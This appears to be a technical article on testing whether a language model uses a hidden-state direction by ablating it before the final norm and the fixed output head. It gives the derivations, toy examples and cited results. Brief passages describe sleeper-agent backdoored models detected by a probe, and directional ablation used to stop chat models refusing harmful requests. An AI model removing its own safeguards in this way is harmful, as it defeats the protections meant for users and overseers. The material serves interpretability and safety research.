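# Testing whether a language model uses a hidden-state direction by removing it before the fixed output head

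## Readable directions, used directions and the parts of the test

A language model turns text into vectors, transforms them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The vector at a token position is called the hidden state at that position. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, often find that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. For example, hidden states for true statements may lie further along some direction than those for false ones. The property is then readable from the hidden state, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

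One way to test whether a model uses a direction is to set the hidden state's component along it to zero, pass the edited state through the unchanged output layer, and compare the new next-token predictions with the old ones. When the edit comes after the last layer, the test takes very little compute, adding only one vector subtraction to the final steps the model would run anyway. The result is easy to misread because the subtraction shortens the state as well as changing where it points.

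### From the last hidden state to a prediction

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT and Llama, as a running sum. Each position starts with a vector for its token, and every layer adds two more vectors to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on the position by itself. The running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ performs the update

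$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

After the last layer, the sum is the final hidden state $h$, a list of $d$ numbers. "Hidden state" without a named layer means $h$. Whatever the model has computed from the preceding text can affect the next-token prediction at this position only through $h$, which makes $h$ a good place for a test.

Three steps remain. The final norm comes first. If it is a LayerNorm, it subtracts the mean of the $d$ coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Llama and many other current models have an RMSNorm instead, which skips the mean and divides by the root mean square,

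$$s(h) = \sqrt{\|h\|^2/d + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vector that enters the final norm is the pre-norm state and the vector that leaves it is the post-norm state.

The output head, or unembedding, is then applied to the post-norm state. It is a fixed matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token, and the dot product of a token's row with the state is that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax turns the logits $\ell_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{\ell_i} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) removes any such shared shift before analysing the head.

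Take a vocabulary of four tokens, "Paris", "Lyon", "Rome" and "the", with logits 4, 3, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. Five measurements describe such an output:

- The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, about −0.36 for "Paris".
- The rank of a token is its place when the logits stand in descending order, so "Rome" has rank 3.
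- The margin is the difference between two tokens' logits, by default the original top token minus its strongest rival, here 4 − 3 = 1.
- The entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how widely the probability is spread, and comes to 0.77 here against a maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely tokens.
- Top-k identity is the set of k tokens with the highest logits, compared before and after the ablation: for k = 2 the set is "Paris" and "Lyon", and an edit that lifted "Rome" above "Lyon" would change it.

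### Finding a direction

A direction is a unit vector $u$ in hidden-state space, and the component of a hidden state $h$ along it is the dot product $h \cdot u$. The two usual ways to find a direction both start from a set of labeled texts.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the label from the hidden state while the language model's weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no property, it learns a weight vector $w$ and a threshold, which together define a flat boundary between the two classes. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to that boundary, so $u = w/\|w\|$ is the direction along which the probe separates the classes.

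The other method averages the hidden states of each class, subtracts one mean from the other, and scales the result to length one, so it needs no classifier. The two methods generally give different vectors from the same data because a trained probe also accounts for how the coordinates vary within each class.

A difference of means can be a very good detector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden harmful policy. The experimenters took prompts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the mean state for "no" from the mean state for "yes". The component of new states along the resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs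 with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input outscored a random untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. That is enough for a monitor, because it can flag the right inputs even if the model's own computation doesn't depend on that direction.

### Readable and used

A probe's high accuracy shows that the model's hidden state correlates with a property, but not that the model uses that property to reach its output. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this limit to the separate training of the model and the probe. The language model learns its task first, and the probe then learns a different task from the model's stored states. Neither the probe's training nor its score depends on what the model does with those states.

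Models encode some properties they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built synthetic data in which they could vary how relevant a property was to the main task. Their probes recovered the property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise. When they made the models' representations smaller, probe accuracy fell while accuracy on the main task held steady. Spare capacity in the hidden state therefore seems to be part of the reason models encode such properties, and large language models have a great deal of it.

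To learn whether a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene on it. Belinkov reviews a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used the gradients of a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's hidden states. The model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement, so at least this probe had found something the model relied on.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went the other way and removed properties. Their subject was BERT, a model that predicts words inside a sentence, and their tool was iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear probe, deleted from the states every direction it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. The edited final states then went into BERT's original word-prediction layer. As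 a control they deleted equally many random directions. All accuracies are percentages:

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, intact | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
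| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe detects the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the same answer, yet removing this information does not reduce BERT's prediction accuracy. Coarse part of speech is only somewhat easier for a probe to read, but removing it eliminates about a third of BERT's correct predictions. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the damage done by removal, though six is a small sample.

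The random-direction column matters as much as the one beside it, because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states ruins the predictions. Most of the collapse in the dependency row is therefore little evidence about dependency labels. In these runs, BERT's input also included the word it was predicting. When the experimenters masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase-start directions lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.71% to 56.89%, compared with 57.46% for random directions. "Not used" is therefore better read as "hardly used, under these conditions".

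The usual test today is smaller. Directional ablation replaces the state by

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u,$$

which deletes one direction and leaves everything at right angles to it in place; it became common after Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used it to stop chat models from refusing harmful requests.

The gap between what can be read from a hidden state and what the model uses also appears in newer models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. They broke the model's layer-20 states into features, a large dictionary of learned directions of which only a few are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the True–False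 margin responded to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements. Ablating 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features therefore affected the output, though less than the shared ones did, and ablating them moved the probe's score about five times as far as ablating the shared ones.

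### Why the output head stays fixed

In the last-layer test, the output head's weights must stay fixed. Ferrando and colleagues point out that its weight matrix, $W_U$, can itself be seen as a set of probe weights, with the vocabulary tokens as classes. Retraining it on ablated states would amount to fitting a new probe, which could read the information from other directions in the hidden state.

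In a toy case from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), the hidden state holds the same bit $y$ in both of its coordinates, $h = (y, y)$, and the output head has weight only on the first. Ablating the first coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The original head then produces the same logits whatever $y$ is, and the change in its predictions is evidence that it depended on that coordinate. A retrained head would move its weight to the second coordinate and the predictions would recover, much as Jiang's refitted probes recovered their accuracy after real ablations. That recovery would prove that $y$ is still readable from the state, which a probe already tests, but it would not test whether the original head used the first coordinate.

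In one control, Elazar and colleagues retrained the final layer to check whether the removal had destroyed more than the intended property. They attached a short vector encoding the correct label to each ablated state and trained a new decision layer on the result. For coarse part of speech, word accuracy rose from 61.92% to 97.26%, above the intact model's 94.12%. Some of that gain came from the extra label and training, since the same treatment without any removal also raised accuracy, by 3 to 4 points. The control is reasonable for their question, but its score can exceed the original model's, so it doesn't measure what that model relied on.

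There is also a practical reason to keep the output head fixed. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) notes that some models use the transposed input embedding matrix instead of a separate unembedding. Retraining the head of such a model in place would also change how it represents its input.

### Content or length

Even with every weight frozen, removing the direction makes $h'$ shorter than $h$, unless $h \cdot u$ was already zero. The change may be small, as in the Gemma experiment, where ablating the shared features shortened the state by 5.7% on average. The effect of this shortening depends on whether the edit comes before or after the final norm.

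RMSNorm divides the state by its length, so halving the whole state before the norm would leave the logits practically unchanged. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) concludes from this that the state's length does not affect which answer wins. After the norm, no later step rescales the state, so in a head without a bias term the logits shrink in proportion to it. In the four-token example, halving the post-norm state changes the logits to 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Every token keeps its rank, but the probability of "Paris" drops from 0.70 to 0.51. Someone who ablated a direction and looked only at that probability might well report that the model uses the direction, even though shrinking the state without removing any direction can produce the same drop.

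Ablation deletes a component of the hidden state and also shortens the state. If the predictions change, the cause could be the lost content or only the reduced length.

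## The subtraction and its effect on the logits

Only the final norm and the output head come after the last block, so we can derive the ablation's effect on every logit in a few lines of algebra. The effect depends on whether the subtraction comes before or after the norm. The post-norm case is simpler.

### Subtracting after the norm

Let $x$ be the post-norm state and let $z = W_U x$ be the vector of logits, with one entry per token. Ablation replaces $x$ by $x - (x \cdot u)u$. Because the output head is linear, the new logits are

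$$z' = W_U\big(x - (x \cdot u)u\big) = z - (x \cdot u)\,W_U u.$$

The vector $W_U u$ is the footprint of the direction. Its entry for a token is the dot product of that token's row of $W_U$ with $u$, which is how far the token's logit falls for each unit of the component $x \cdot u$ removed. The footprint is the same for every text but the component varies, so removing the direction changes the tokens' logits in fixed proportions, by amounts that scale with the component.

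The four-token example works with a state of only two coordinates. Take $x = (2, 1)$ and remove $u = (1, 0)$, so that the component is 2:

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Logit before | Footprint | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 2) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Lyon | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rome | (−0.5, 2) | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction lowers the logit of "Paris" by 2 and raises the logit of "Rome" by 1. The logit of "Lyon" doesn't change, but "Lyon" is now the top token, with a probability of 0.56. A token's rank can therefore rise or fall even when its own logit stays the same.

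The subtraction changes the difference between the logits of tokens $i$ and $j$ by $-(x \cdot u)(f_i - f_j)$, where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are their footprint entries. If the footprint has the same entry for every token, the logit differences stay the same, and so do the probabilities, however large the component is. A probe could still read a property perfectly along such a direction.

### Subtracting before the norm

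For a pre-norm state $h$, the norm responds to the edit. Take an RMSNorm whose learned gains form a diagonal matrix $G$, and leave out the tiny constant $\epsilon$ for now. The norm divides by $\|h\|/\sqrt{d}$, so the logits of the intact state are

$$z = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{W_U G h}{\|h\|}.$$

Write $\kappa = (h \cdot u)/\|h\|$ for the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $u$. The ablated state $h' = h - (h \cdot u)u$ is at right angles to $u$, so by Pythagoras

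$$\|h'\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - (h \cdot u)^2 = \|h\|^2(1 - \kappa^2).$$

Putting $h'$ and its length into the formula for the logits gives

$$z' = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{W_U G\,(h - \|h\|\kappa\,u)}{\|h\|\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}} = \tau\left[z - \sqrt{d}\,\kappa\,W_U G u\right], \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}.$$

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, state and prove this identity.

The footprint is now $W_U G u$, because the gain rescales each coordinate of the removed vector separately before it reaches the output head. The factor $\sqrt{d}\,\kappa$ replaces the component. It equals $h \cdot u$ divided by the root mean square of $h$, so doubling $h$ does not change it.

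The remaining factor, $\tau$, comes from the norm. The ablated state is shorter, so the norm divides by a smaller number and every logit grows by the same proportion. This changes the tokens' probabilities but can't change their ranking, because $\tau$ is positive. Restoring the state's length before the norm doesn't undo this scaling.

The factor $\tau$ has little effect when the cosine $\kappa$ is small. It is 1.005 at $\kappa = 0.1$, 1.15 at 0.5 and 2.29 at 0.9. The term subtracted inside the brackets is proportional to $\kappa$, and $\sqrt{d}$ makes it large even when $\kappa$ is small.

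In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B to tell upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers just before the first token of the answer. The pre-norm state's cosine with the probe direction averaged 0.36 before refusals and 0.10 before wrong answers. The states have 2,048 coordinates, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 45. At those average cosines, ablation would subtract 16.3 times the footprint before a refusal and 4.5 times the footprint before a wrong answer, and $\tau$ would be 1.07 and 1.005 respectively.

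Kazei also passed a probe direction through the final RMSNorm and the output head as if it were a hidden state. For a direction $u$ this gives $\sqrt{d}\,W_U G u$, which is the pre-norm footprint times a constant. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", and nearly all of the model's refusals open with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". In this case, the footprint shows which first word's logit an ablation would lower, without running the model on any questions.

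In the toy example, suppose the pre-norm state is $h = (3, 3)$ and the gains are 2 and 1. The root mean square of $h$ is 3, so the norm scales $h$ to (1, 1), and the gains turn this into $x = (2, 1)$. Removing $u = (1, 0)$ before the norm leaves (0, 3). The cosine between $u$ and $h$ is 0.71, which makes $\tau = 1.41$, so the new logits are 1.41 times (2, 3, 2, 0), or about 2.83, 4.24, 2.83 and 0. "Lyon" is again the most likely token, but its probability is 0.67 instead of the 0.56 it has when $u$ is removed after the norm.

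The identity still holds exactly with $\epsilon$ included if $\sqrt{d}\,\kappa$ becomes $(h \cdot u)/s(h)$ and $\tau$ becomes $s(h)/s(h')$, where $s$ is the norm's divisor. If the edit subtracts only $s_0$ times the component, the footprint term is multiplied by $s_0$ and $\tau$ becomes $(1 - s_0(2 - s_0)\kappa^2)^{-1/2}$. Because $\tau$ is positive and scales every logit equally, the bracket alone determines the strength at which the top token changes.

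### When the gain is uneven

In the example so far, both sites removed the same content and differed only by $\tau$ because $u$ lay along a coordinate axis. For most directions, the two sites remove different amounts.

Suppose a researcher has a direction $u$ for the pre-norm state and wants to carry it across the norm. The obvious candidate is $Gu$, since the gain turns a movement along $u$ into a movement along $Gu$. Rescaled to length one, it gives a post-norm ablation that subtracts some multiple of $Gu$ from $x$, just as the pre-norm ablation does apart from $\tau$. The multiples are

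$$\frac{h \cdot u}{s(h)} \quad \text{before the norm}, \qquad \frac{h \cdot G^2 u}{s(h)\,\|Gu\|^2} \quad \text{after it.}$$

They agree for every state only if $G^2 u$ is parallel to $u$, which requires gains of equal size on all coordinates where $u$ is nonzero. A trained model's gains are seldom that uniform, and a direction from a probe usually spreads over most coordinates.

Ablating before the norm rather than after it can change which token ranks first. With the same $h = (3, 3)$ and gains 2 and 1, and with $u = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the component $h \cdot u$ is zero, so ablating $u$ before the norm changes nothing and "Paris" stays on top. After the norm, the corresponding vector $Gu$ is proportional to $(2, -1)$, and $x = (2, 1)$ has a component along it. Removing that component leaves $(0.8, 1.6)$, the logits become 4.0, 4.8, 2.8 and 0, and "Lyon" overtakes "Paris". A researcher who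 treated the two ablations as the same test would get contradictory results about whether the model uses the direction.

The mismatch arises because ablation uses $u$ twice, once to measure the component and once to subtract it, and the two uses cross the norm differently. A movement $\delta$ of the pre-norm state becomes $G\delta/s(h)$ after the norm if the divisor stays fixed. For measuring, the relevant equation is

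$$x \cdot w = \frac{h \cdot Gw}{s(h)},$$

so a probe that reads the post-norm state along $w$ is really reading the pre-norm state along $Gw$. Going the other way, the component of $h$ along $u$ appears in the post-norm state along $G^{-1}u$. To copy a pre-norm ablation after the norm, apart from $\tau$, one has to measure along one vector and subtract along another:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot G^{-1}u)\,Gu.$$

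This is no longer directional ablation at the post-norm site, but it gives the right answer in the toy case, where $x \cdot G^{-1}u$ is zero and the edit does nothing.

### Centring, biases and soft caps

LayerNorm adds two steps, the subtraction of the mean and the learned offset. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives one formula that covers both norms,

$$\text{norm}(h) = \frac{G P h}{\sigma(h)} + b,$$

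in which $P$ subtracts the mean of the coordinates, $\sigma(h)$ is the divisor and $b$ is the offset. For an RMSNorm, $P$ does nothing and $b$ is zero. The paper then moves the centring and the gain onto the output head's rows, so that token $t$ with row $w_t$ has the effective row $P(Gw_t)$. The dot product of this effective row with $u$ is the token's entry in the pre-norm footprint, which under LayerNorm is $W_U G P u$.

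Centring removes the mean part of $u$ before it reaches the output head. If every coordinate of $u$ is the same, $Pu$ is zero and the ablation has no effect. If the coordinates differ but their mean is nonzero, the mean still distorts the ablation, because it enters the component $h \cdot u$ even though the norm would have discarded it.

For example, the state $h = (11, 9, 10)$ has a mean of 10 and becomes $(1, -1, 0)$ after centring. Ablating $u = (1, 0, 0)$ removes 11 from the first coordinate, 10 of which is the shared mean, and gives $h' = (0, 9, 10)$. The state gets shorter, but its standard deviation rises from 0.82 to 4.50, so the factor $\tau = \sigma(h)/\sigma(h')$ is 0.18 and shrinks the logits instead of enlarging them.

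Centring $u$ and rescaling it to length one before using it fixes the problem. The component then no longer depends on the mean, and the RMSNorm formula applies with the centred state $Ph$ in place of $h$. With the centred direction $(2, -1, -1)/\sqrt{6}$, the same state gives a cosine of 0.87 and $\tau = 2$.

The offset $b$ contributes a constant $W_U b$ to the logits. Some output heads also add a bias $c$ of their own. Neither depends on the state, so together they form a fixed vector $k = W_U b + c$, and the pre-norm result becomes

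$$z' = k + \tau\left[(z - k) - \frac{h \cdot u}{\sigma(h)}\,W_U G P u\right].$$

Since $\tau$ multiplies the bracket but not $k$, it can now change the order of the tokens. Suppose the bracket is 2.0 for one token and 1.5 for another, and $k$ is 0 for the first and 0.6 for the second. With $\tau = 1$ their logits are 2.0 and 2.1, so the second token ranks higher. With $\tau = 1.5$ they are 3.0 and 2.85, so the first does. Therefore, $\tau$ is guaranteed to preserve the order only if $k$ adds the same amount to every logit.

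At the post-norm site, the output bias is in both $z$ and $z'$, so the formula $z' = z - (x \cdot u)W_U u$ still holds. The norm's offset $b$ is already part of $x$, so the removed component includes $b \cdot u$, which is the same for every text. An ablation can therefore change predictions partly by removing a constant that carries no information about the property.

Gemma-2 also applies a soft cap, $30\tanh(z/30)$, to each logit $z$, which keeps it between −30 and 30. The formulas above describe the logits before the cap. As Dang and Ngo point out, the cap is an increasing function, so it doesn't change which token has the highest logit. But it compresses large values. A drop from 10 to 5 before the cap becomes a drop of about 4.7 after it, while a drop from 40 to 35 becomes a drop of only about 1.4.

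The cap also means that adding the same number to every logit can change the probabilities, because it shrinks logits of different sizes by different proportions. A footprint with equal entries can therefore have a small effect on the probabilities. Probabilities and entropies have to be computed from the capped logits, and any reported margin needs to be labeled as capped or uncapped.

### A direction fitted on a different tensor

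So far the direction and the subtraction have belonged to the same site, but a common software convention can put them at different sites without any warning. When Hugging Face's Transformers library is asked for the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 blocks, it returns 29 tensors, starting with the input to the first block. Kazei notes that the next 27 are raw block outputs, but that the library applies the final RMSNorm before it records the last one. The raw output of block 28 is therefore not in the list. Jiang reports the same behaviour for GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models.

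A probe trained on the last tensor in the list gives a post-norm direction. Researchers usually intervene with a hook, a function that runs when a chosen block finishes and can replace the block's output. A hook on the last block edits the pre-norm state. Both tensors have the same number of coordinates, so the code can subtract the post-norm direction from the pre-norm state without an error.

Removing a post-norm direction from the pre-norm state doesn't remove the component that the probe measures. In the toy model, the post-norm state $x = (2, 1)$ has a component of 2.0 along the post-norm direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. Mistakenly removing the component along $u$ from the pre-norm state $h = (3, 3)$ gives (0.48, −0.36). After the norm and the gains, this becomes about (2.26, −0.85), which still has a component of 0.68 along $u$. A correct post-norm ablation would have reduced that component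 to zero. Measuring the component again after the edit, at the site where the probe was trained, is a quick way to catch the mistake.

Kazei trained probes before and after the norm in Qwen3-1.7B. They were almost equally accurate, at 88.9% and 89.4%, but their directions had a cosine of only 0.49. He then scaled each direction to about 0.9 times the length of the pre-norm state and added it to that state on held-out questions. Despite the probes' similar accuracy, the pre-norm direction changed the first token to the opening of a refusal in 41% of cases, and the post-norm direction did so in 92%.

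The direction from the other site had the stronger effect, so the experiment doesn't show that a mismatch weakens an intervention. Kazei's explanation is that the post-norm state is only one linear map away from the logits, and that a probe trained there finds a direction with more influence on them.

The result also doesn't directly apply to ablation. Addition moves every state by the same amount, regardless of the state's component along the direction, whereas ablation removes only that component. The direction that has less effect when added could therefore have more effect when removed, if the states have larger components along it.

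The norm does not fully explain the low cosine either. Two of Kazei's post-norm probes had a cosine of 0.33 with each other, one trained on all the refusals and wrong answers and the other only on questions about events after the model's training data ends. A probe's direction can therefore vary a great deal with the training examples alone. The comparison does show that two probes with nearly the same accuracy can give interventions of very different strength, so a report of an ablation has to state which tensor the probe was fitted on and which tensor was edited.

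The opposite mistake is to send a pre-norm state straight to the output head. If the norm only divided the state by a positive number, skipping it would multiply every logit of a bias-free output head by that number. Du and Ma (2026) prove in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* that such a multiplication preserves the top token and only scales the margins between logits.

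The norm's gains do more than rescale the state, and so do the centring and offset in a LayerNorm. In the toy model, the state $h = (3, 3)$ gives "Paris" and "Lyon" a logit of 9 each without the norm, but with the norm the logit for "Paris" is higher by 1. A test that leaves out the norm therefore measures changes from a baseline that isn't the model's own prediction, so those changes are not evidence about the model.

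### One ablated prediction

After a pre-norm edit, only the final norm, the output head and any soft cap remain before the prediction, and a post-norm edit comes after the norm too. No later block can compensate for the missing component or amplify its loss, so the effect on the logits has a closed formula here but not at earlier layers.

The edit can't affect other positions within the same forward pass. Attention in the last block uses the outputs of the previous block, so no position uses the last block's output at another position. The cached keys and values don't depend on that output either. One ordinary pass over a text therefore produces all the states the test needs, and the ablated prediction at each position can be computed separately. During generation, the edit can affect later text, because if the ablated logits lead to a different token, that token becomes input to the next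 pass and everything after it may differ.

Whatever earlier blocks computed using the direction is already part of $h$, and the subtraction removes only the component along the direction that remains at the end.

The procedure below makes one ablated prediction at either site. The direction must have length one and come from states at the chosen site. For a LayerNorm model at the pre-norm site, it must also be centred first. In the code, `norm` is the model's complete final norm, including its gain and any offset, `c` is the output bias, or zero if there is none, and `cap` applies the model's soft cap, or does nothing if there is none.

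```
run the model once on the text
h       = raw output of the last block at the chosen position
z_model = the model's own logits at that position

define head(x) = cap(W_U x + c)

x = norm(h)
z = head(x)
stop unless z matches z_model      # catches a state that is already normalised

if the site is pre-norm:
    h_ablated = h - (h · u) u
    x_ablated = norm(h_ablated)    # computes a new divisor
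if the site is post-norm:
    x_ablated = x - (x · u) u

z_ablated = head(x_ablated)
compare z_ablated with z, and softmax(z_ablated) with softmax(z)
```

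## Restoring the norm after the subtraction

Ablation shortens the state, so some researchers scale the ablated state back to its original length, a step called norm restoration. Foo and Lee (2026) do this in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* when they remove a refusal-related direction from models that take spoken requests. In the last-layer test, restoring the length before the final norm has no effect. Restoring it after the norm usually makes the model more confident in the ranking that the ablation has already produced, so the remaining change in the predictions may not come only from the lost content.

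### How much length the ablation removes

Let $\kappa$ now be the cosine between $u$ and the state that the researcher edits, at either site. For a post-norm state $x$ with ablated version $x'$, Pythagoras gives the same result as it did before the norm:

$$\|x'\| = \|x\|\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\|x\|}{\|x'\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}.$$

To restore the norm, the researcher multiplies $x'$ by $\rho$, which has the same values as $\tau$: 1.005 at $\kappa = 0.1$, 1.25 at 0.6 and 2.29 at 0.9. The final norm applies $\tau$ automatically after a pre-norm edit, but the researcher has to apply $\rho$ as a separate step.

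The ablation also changes the state's direction. Since $x \cdot x' = \|x\|^2(1-\kappa^2)$, the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $x'$ is $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$. The angle is about 6° at $\kappa = 0.1$, 37° at 0.6 and 64° at 0.9. Restoring the norm stretches $x'$ without changing its direction, so ablation with restoration amounts to rotating the state until it is perpendicular to $u$.

If the state lies entirely along $u$, the ablation leaves the zero vector, which cannot be rescaled to the original norm. Dang and Ngo show that this can happen only when the edit subtracts exactly the whole component. They also point out that subtracting twice the component reflects the state and preserves its norm. That edit needs no rescaling, but it reverses the sign of the component instead of setting it to zero.

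### After the norm, the ranking stays the same

Suppose the output head has no bias. Because the head is linear, stretching the ablated state by $\rho$ multiplies all its logits by $\rho$:

$$z'' = W_U(\rho x') = \rho z', \qquad z''_i - z''_j = \rho\,(z'_i - z'_j).$$

Since $\rho$ is positive, restoring the norm preserves the sign of the difference between any two logits, and tied logits stay tied. Each token's rank and the top-k set for every k are therefore unchanged.

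The margins grow by the factor $\rho$, and the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is raised to the power $\rho$:

$$\frac{p''_i}{p''_j} = \left(\frac{p'_i}{p'_j}\right)^{\rho}.$$

If one token is twice as likely as another after an ablation with $\kappa = 0.9$, restoration makes it 4.9 times as likely. Restoration also raises the top token's probability and lowers the entropy, unless all the logits are equal.

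Restoring the norm therefore works like lowering the temperature, the number by which text-generation software divides all the logits before it samples a token. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens. Restoration has the same effect as keeping the raw ablated logits and setting the temperature to $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$, which is 0.8 at $\kappa = 0.6$. Dang and Ngo make the same point about $\tau$. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the top token, the restored and unrestored versions generate the same text.

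With an output bias this guarantee fails, as it does for $\tau$, because restoration multiplies every part of a logit except the bias.

When a model soft-caps its logits, restoring the norm preserves their order but does not always widen the margin between them. If two logits are 30 and 25 after the ablation, and the cosine between the hidden state and the removed direction is 0.6, restoration raises them to 37.5 and 31.25 before the cap. After Gemma-2's cap, the margin is 2.1 with restoration and 2.4 without it, because the cap compresses larger values more.

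### Before the norm, restoration does nothing

If a researcher multiplies the pre-norm state by any positive number $a$, the RMSNorm's divisor also grows by $a$, and the two cancel:

$$\frac{G(ah)}{s(ah)} = \frac{aGh}{a\,s(h)} = \frac{Gh}{s(h)}.$$

The ablated state and its restored version therefore give the same post-norm state and the same logits. LayerNorm also cancels the factor, because restoring the norm multiplies both the centred state and its standard deviation by $a$.

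An output bias doesn't change this, because the output head adds it after the norm.

The constant $\epsilon$ inside the norm makes the cancellation slightly inexact. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and a state whose root mean square is 1, doubling the state changes the normalised result by about four parts in a million. Dang and Ngo judged the effect of $\epsilon$ too small to show up in their check, which compared predicted first tokens with those the models produced.

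Raw and restored ablation at the pre-norm site are therefore the same result reported twice. Comparing them is still a quick test of the code. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, the rescaling was probably applied in the wrong place.

### Raw and restored, frozen and live

So far the final norm has been live, meaning it computes a new divisor for the ablated state. A frozen norm instead applies the divisor recorded from the intact state. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* freezes the norm, so that the normalised state changes linearly with any edit.

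If the gain has the same value $g$ on every coordinate, each version of the pre-norm edit has an exact counterpart after the norm. The post-norm state is $x = gh/s(h)$. Ablating it and leaving it short gives

$$x - (x \cdot u)u = \frac{g\,\big(h - (h \cdot u)u\big)}{s(h)} = \frac{g h'}{s(h)},$$

which is the pre-norm ablation with a frozen norm. With a uniform gain, and with $\epsilon$ left out, every post-norm state has length $g\sqrt{d}$. Restoring the norm therefore gives

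$$g\sqrt{d}\;\frac{h'}{\|h'\|} = \frac{g h'}{s(h')},$$

which is the pre-norm ablation with a live norm.

Raw ablation after the norm subtracts one component from the state and passes the rest to the output head unchanged. Restored ablation gives the head the state that the final norm would have produced if the last block's output had lacked that component. The choice between them determines whether the test accounts for how the removal would affect the final norm.

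When the gains are uneven, restoring the norm only approximately matches the effect of the live norm, even where the two sites remove the same content. In the toy model with gains 2 and 1, removing the first coordinate of the post-norm state (2, 1) leaves (0, 1). Restoring the original length multiplies this by 2.24, while the live norm multiplies it by 1.41. The probability of "Lyon" is therefore 0.56 after the raw ablation, 0.67 with the live norm, and 0.82 with the length restored.

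The restored state is too long in this example because RMSNorm fixes the length only before the gains are applied, $\|G^{-1}x\| = \sqrt{d}$, and uneven gains then give different outputs different lengths. Ablating before the norm and then running it would include the norm's own response to the ablation.

A LayerNorm's offset also breaks the match. Restoring the norm scales up the offset along with everything else, but the model always adds the offset unscaled, after the division.

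### Four arms

To separate removal from shortening, an experiment at the post-norm site needs four versions of the state, or arms:

| Arm | State given to the output head | Length | Component along $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | $x$ | original | original |
| Scale-only | $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\;x$ | reduced | reduced in proportion |
| Ablated | $x - (x \cdot u)u$ | reduced | zero |
| Ablated and restored | $\big(x - (x \cdot u)u\big)/\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$ | original | zero |

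The scale-only control has the length of the ablated state but the direction of the intact one. Without an output bias, it ranks the tokens exactly as the intact state does, and the ablated and restored arms also share a ranking. Any change in ranking between the intact and ablated arms must therefore come from the removal, and restoring the norm doesn't affect this finding.

Margins are harder to interpret. Let $m$ be the margin between two tokens in the intact state, and let $m'$ be their margin after the raw ablation. When both states have the original length, removal changes the margin by $\rho m' - m$. When both have the reduced length, the change is $m' - m/\rho$. This is the first change divided by $\rho$, so the two changes always have the same sign.

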